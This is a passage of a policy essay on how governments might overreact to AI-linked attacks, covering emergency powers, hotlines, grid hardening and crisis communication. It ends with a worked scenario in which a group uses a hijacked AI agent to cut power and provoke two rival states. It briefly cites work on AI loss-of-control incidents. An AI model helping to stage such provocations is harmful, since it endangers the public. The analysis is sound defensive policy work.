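In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) warned in October that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. If he is right, a provocateur might only need to add an incident to an existing sense of crisis.

There is some evidence of that mood. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), by Frazier and Lisa Klaassen, cites a poll taken after the summer's AI incidents in which half of American adults wanted to pause AI development. Frazier and Klaassen object that proposals for AI "kill switches" don't make clear who could use them, what they would shut off and when. On December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, so the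 speech had no legal effect, as Gioino explains in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). Sanders was also asking Congress to pass a law, which is the ordinary way to act and much less worrying than a decree.

Frazier made a related argument earlier in *Beware of panic policies* (January 2026), which urged lawmakers not to "move fast and ban things" when panic is highest. But he does not reject every emergency power. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) considers how state governments could keep working after an AI emergency, including what powers their legislatures might need and for how long. His October warning is about officials using such powers too early.

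Two other legal scholars, Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, share his concern about existing powers. They write that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks", according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026).

In *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, Chachko and Linos defend the opposite proposal, though they don't discuss AI. They would extend emergency powers beyond national security to economic, health and energy crises, because legislatures are often too deadlocked to deal with them. They also think an emergency can justify lasting change. Under traditional doctrine, a measure must be proportionate to the goal of restoring life as it was before the crisis, so a measure meant to change things will always fail.

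Chachko and Linos instead want courts to ask whether a measure has broad support across parties and institutions, and whether it places an unfair burden on vulnerable groups, even indirectly. A measure would have to pass both tests and have a time limit. They conclude that President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes, because the president-elect and the leaders of both parties supported it, but that President Trump's border wall and President Biden's student loan forgiveness fail.

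The proportionality they would give up differs from the cost test, which allows lasting change if it prevents enough harm. Their approach could therefore permit some good responses to an AI incident that older doctrine would forbid. It might also have stopped the Fable order, which lacked clear bipartisan support and applied to every foreign national.

But agreement between parties is a poor safeguard against provocation, because a successful attack tends to make parties agree. Six weeks after September 11, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. Chachko and Linos accept that fear can create an artificial consensus, and rely on the discrimination test and the time limit to correct it. Neither would have done much to stop the collection of telephone records, which affected nearly everyone alike and was based on a law with a sunset clause. Chachko and Linos also require transparent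 procedures, which might have stopped the programme because it was secret.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, take a position between the two. They want the government to spend heavily on testing, expert staff and information about AI models, because a government that knows more can respond less harshly. They chose not to recommend wider emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Their example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be abusing powers it might badly need in a real emergency.

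They also consider the objection that a government with new powers will start to see problems that seem to call for them. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that powers to gather information are hard to abuse. But the Fable case suggests that information alone is not enough, because by Anthropic's account the government had helped test that model's safeguards.

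### Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures are arrangements that reduce mistrust between states or stop a conflict from escalating. Past examples include verification, limits on military activity and exchanges of information, according to *AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Applied to AI, such measures might prevent miscalculation by letting an accused state explain itself before its rival acts.

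The best-known example is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 because messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, during a war with neighbouring states, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid, so that Soviet officers would not mistake them for an attack.

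A hotline can fail because one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A guilty state can also use a hotline to lie, and AI could let an outsider imitate an official's voice. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance how callers will prove who they are and what evidence they will exchange, such as records from an AI company.

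Hotlines should work best against a third party trying to make two states blame each other. They are less useful when both states know who attacked and each expects the other to escalate.

### Making small attacks do little damage

Stronger infrastructure prevents the first step toward an overreaction, because an attack that barely disrupts anyone's life gives a government little to overreact to. After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand. Manual controls also helped during the attacks on American water systems in July 2026.

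Unlike the other safeguards, hardening does not depend on officials behaving well under pressure. It is also useful whoever the attacker is, and backup systems help in storms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI systems to be secure from the start, which should also give attackers fewer easy openings.

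No country can protect everything. Securing 10,000 sites at $1 million each would cost $10 billion, and an attacker could still choose an unprotected one. Spending should therefore go first to systems whose failure would spread to others, or that people can't do without for a day. Hardening does nothing against a faked video or a stolen database, which can cause alarm without breaking anything.

### Saying what is known and what is not

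On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government quickly blamed ETA and kept doing so as evidence of an Islamist plot emerged. It lost an election three days after the bombings. Many voters thought it had misled them, though its support for the Iraq war was also unpopular.

A careful first statement after an attack would list what officials have confirmed, what they don't yet know and when they will speak next. This makes it easier for them to change their minds, because the government hasn't publicly blamed anyone. It also weakens the provocation, because the attacker doesn't get an official announcement that the country is under attack.

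If officials stay silent, other people may spread their own accounts of what happened. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, by a writer who has worked in humanitarian emergencies, discusses who should speak to the public when false messages are flooding their feeds. The government needs to choose that person, and a channel that is hard to imitate, before an incident. But being too candid can help the attacker by revealing what investigators have missed, and repeatedly admitting ignorance may make officials look helpless.

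### A power cut, hour by hour

Suppose 300,000 homes in one region lose power for two hours at 6 p.m. on a January day, at a cost of $40 million. The power company's records show that the commands came from an AI agent made and run by a company in a rival country, but a small group had launched the agent from a stolen account, hoping the two governments would fight. The group has no second attack planned.

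| Hours after the attack | Improvised response | Response under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minister blames the rival on television | The energy regulator describes the power cut, calls the cause unknown and promises an update in three hours |
| 2 | Power returns, but ministers are already discussing revenge | Power returns, and crews keep the local grid under manual control |
| 4 | Someone leaks the records that name the foreign agent | The regulator confirms the records and adds that anyone could have hired the agent |
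| 6 | The rival denies involvement, and nobody believes it | The rival denies involvement on the hotline and promises the AI company's records; analysts are 60 percent sure it is guilty |
| 10 | The president bans all foreign AI services, and hospitals and ports lose software they rely on | Retaliation needs 90 percent confidence, so the government only blocks the account and keeps AI agents out of the affected company's controls |
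| 20 | Government hackers cut the power in one of the rival's cities | Investigators learn that someone stole the account |
| 30 | The rival hits back | The investigator publishes its provisional findings |

The improvised response costs $5 billion, of which $3 billion comes from a ten-day ban and $2 billion from the exchange of cyberattacks. It prevents nothing and gives the group the conflict it wanted. The response under the rules costs about $100 million.

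A second version of this case differs in one fact. The evidence in the first ten hours is the same, but the group has also got its agent into a dozen other power companies. At hour 30, in freezing weather, four million people lose power for five days. The loss, including deaths, is $12 billion. The hasty ban would have prevented this, because the agent depended on the foreign company's service. The government that overreacted would have lost $5 billion, while the government that followed its rules loses $12.1 billion.

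The rules went wrong because of a threshold. At hour 6, analysts thought there was a 10 percent chance of a larger attack. Cutting off remote access at every power company for a week would have cost $500 million and reduced that chance by four fifths:

0.10 × 0.8 × $12 billion = $960 million

The measure would have been worth almost twice its cost, and it didn't require knowing who was responsible for the attack. But the plan allowed it only after an attack had affected a million homes, and this one had affected 300,000. The government waited for more damage when it should have considered what the agent could do next.

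Even with that mistake, the rules lead to lower expected losses than the other approach unless the chance of a second attack is above about 41 percent. Officials at hour 6 can't tell which version they are in.

Restraint can turn out badly even when the rules are sound. If analysts had put the chance of a larger attack at 3 percent, cutting off remote access would have cost $500 million and prevented an expected $288 million in losses, so waiting would have been right. But the blackout could still have happened, and voters would then have seen a minister who had a warning and did little. If she had lost her job, her successor would have had a strong reason to ignore the rules next time.
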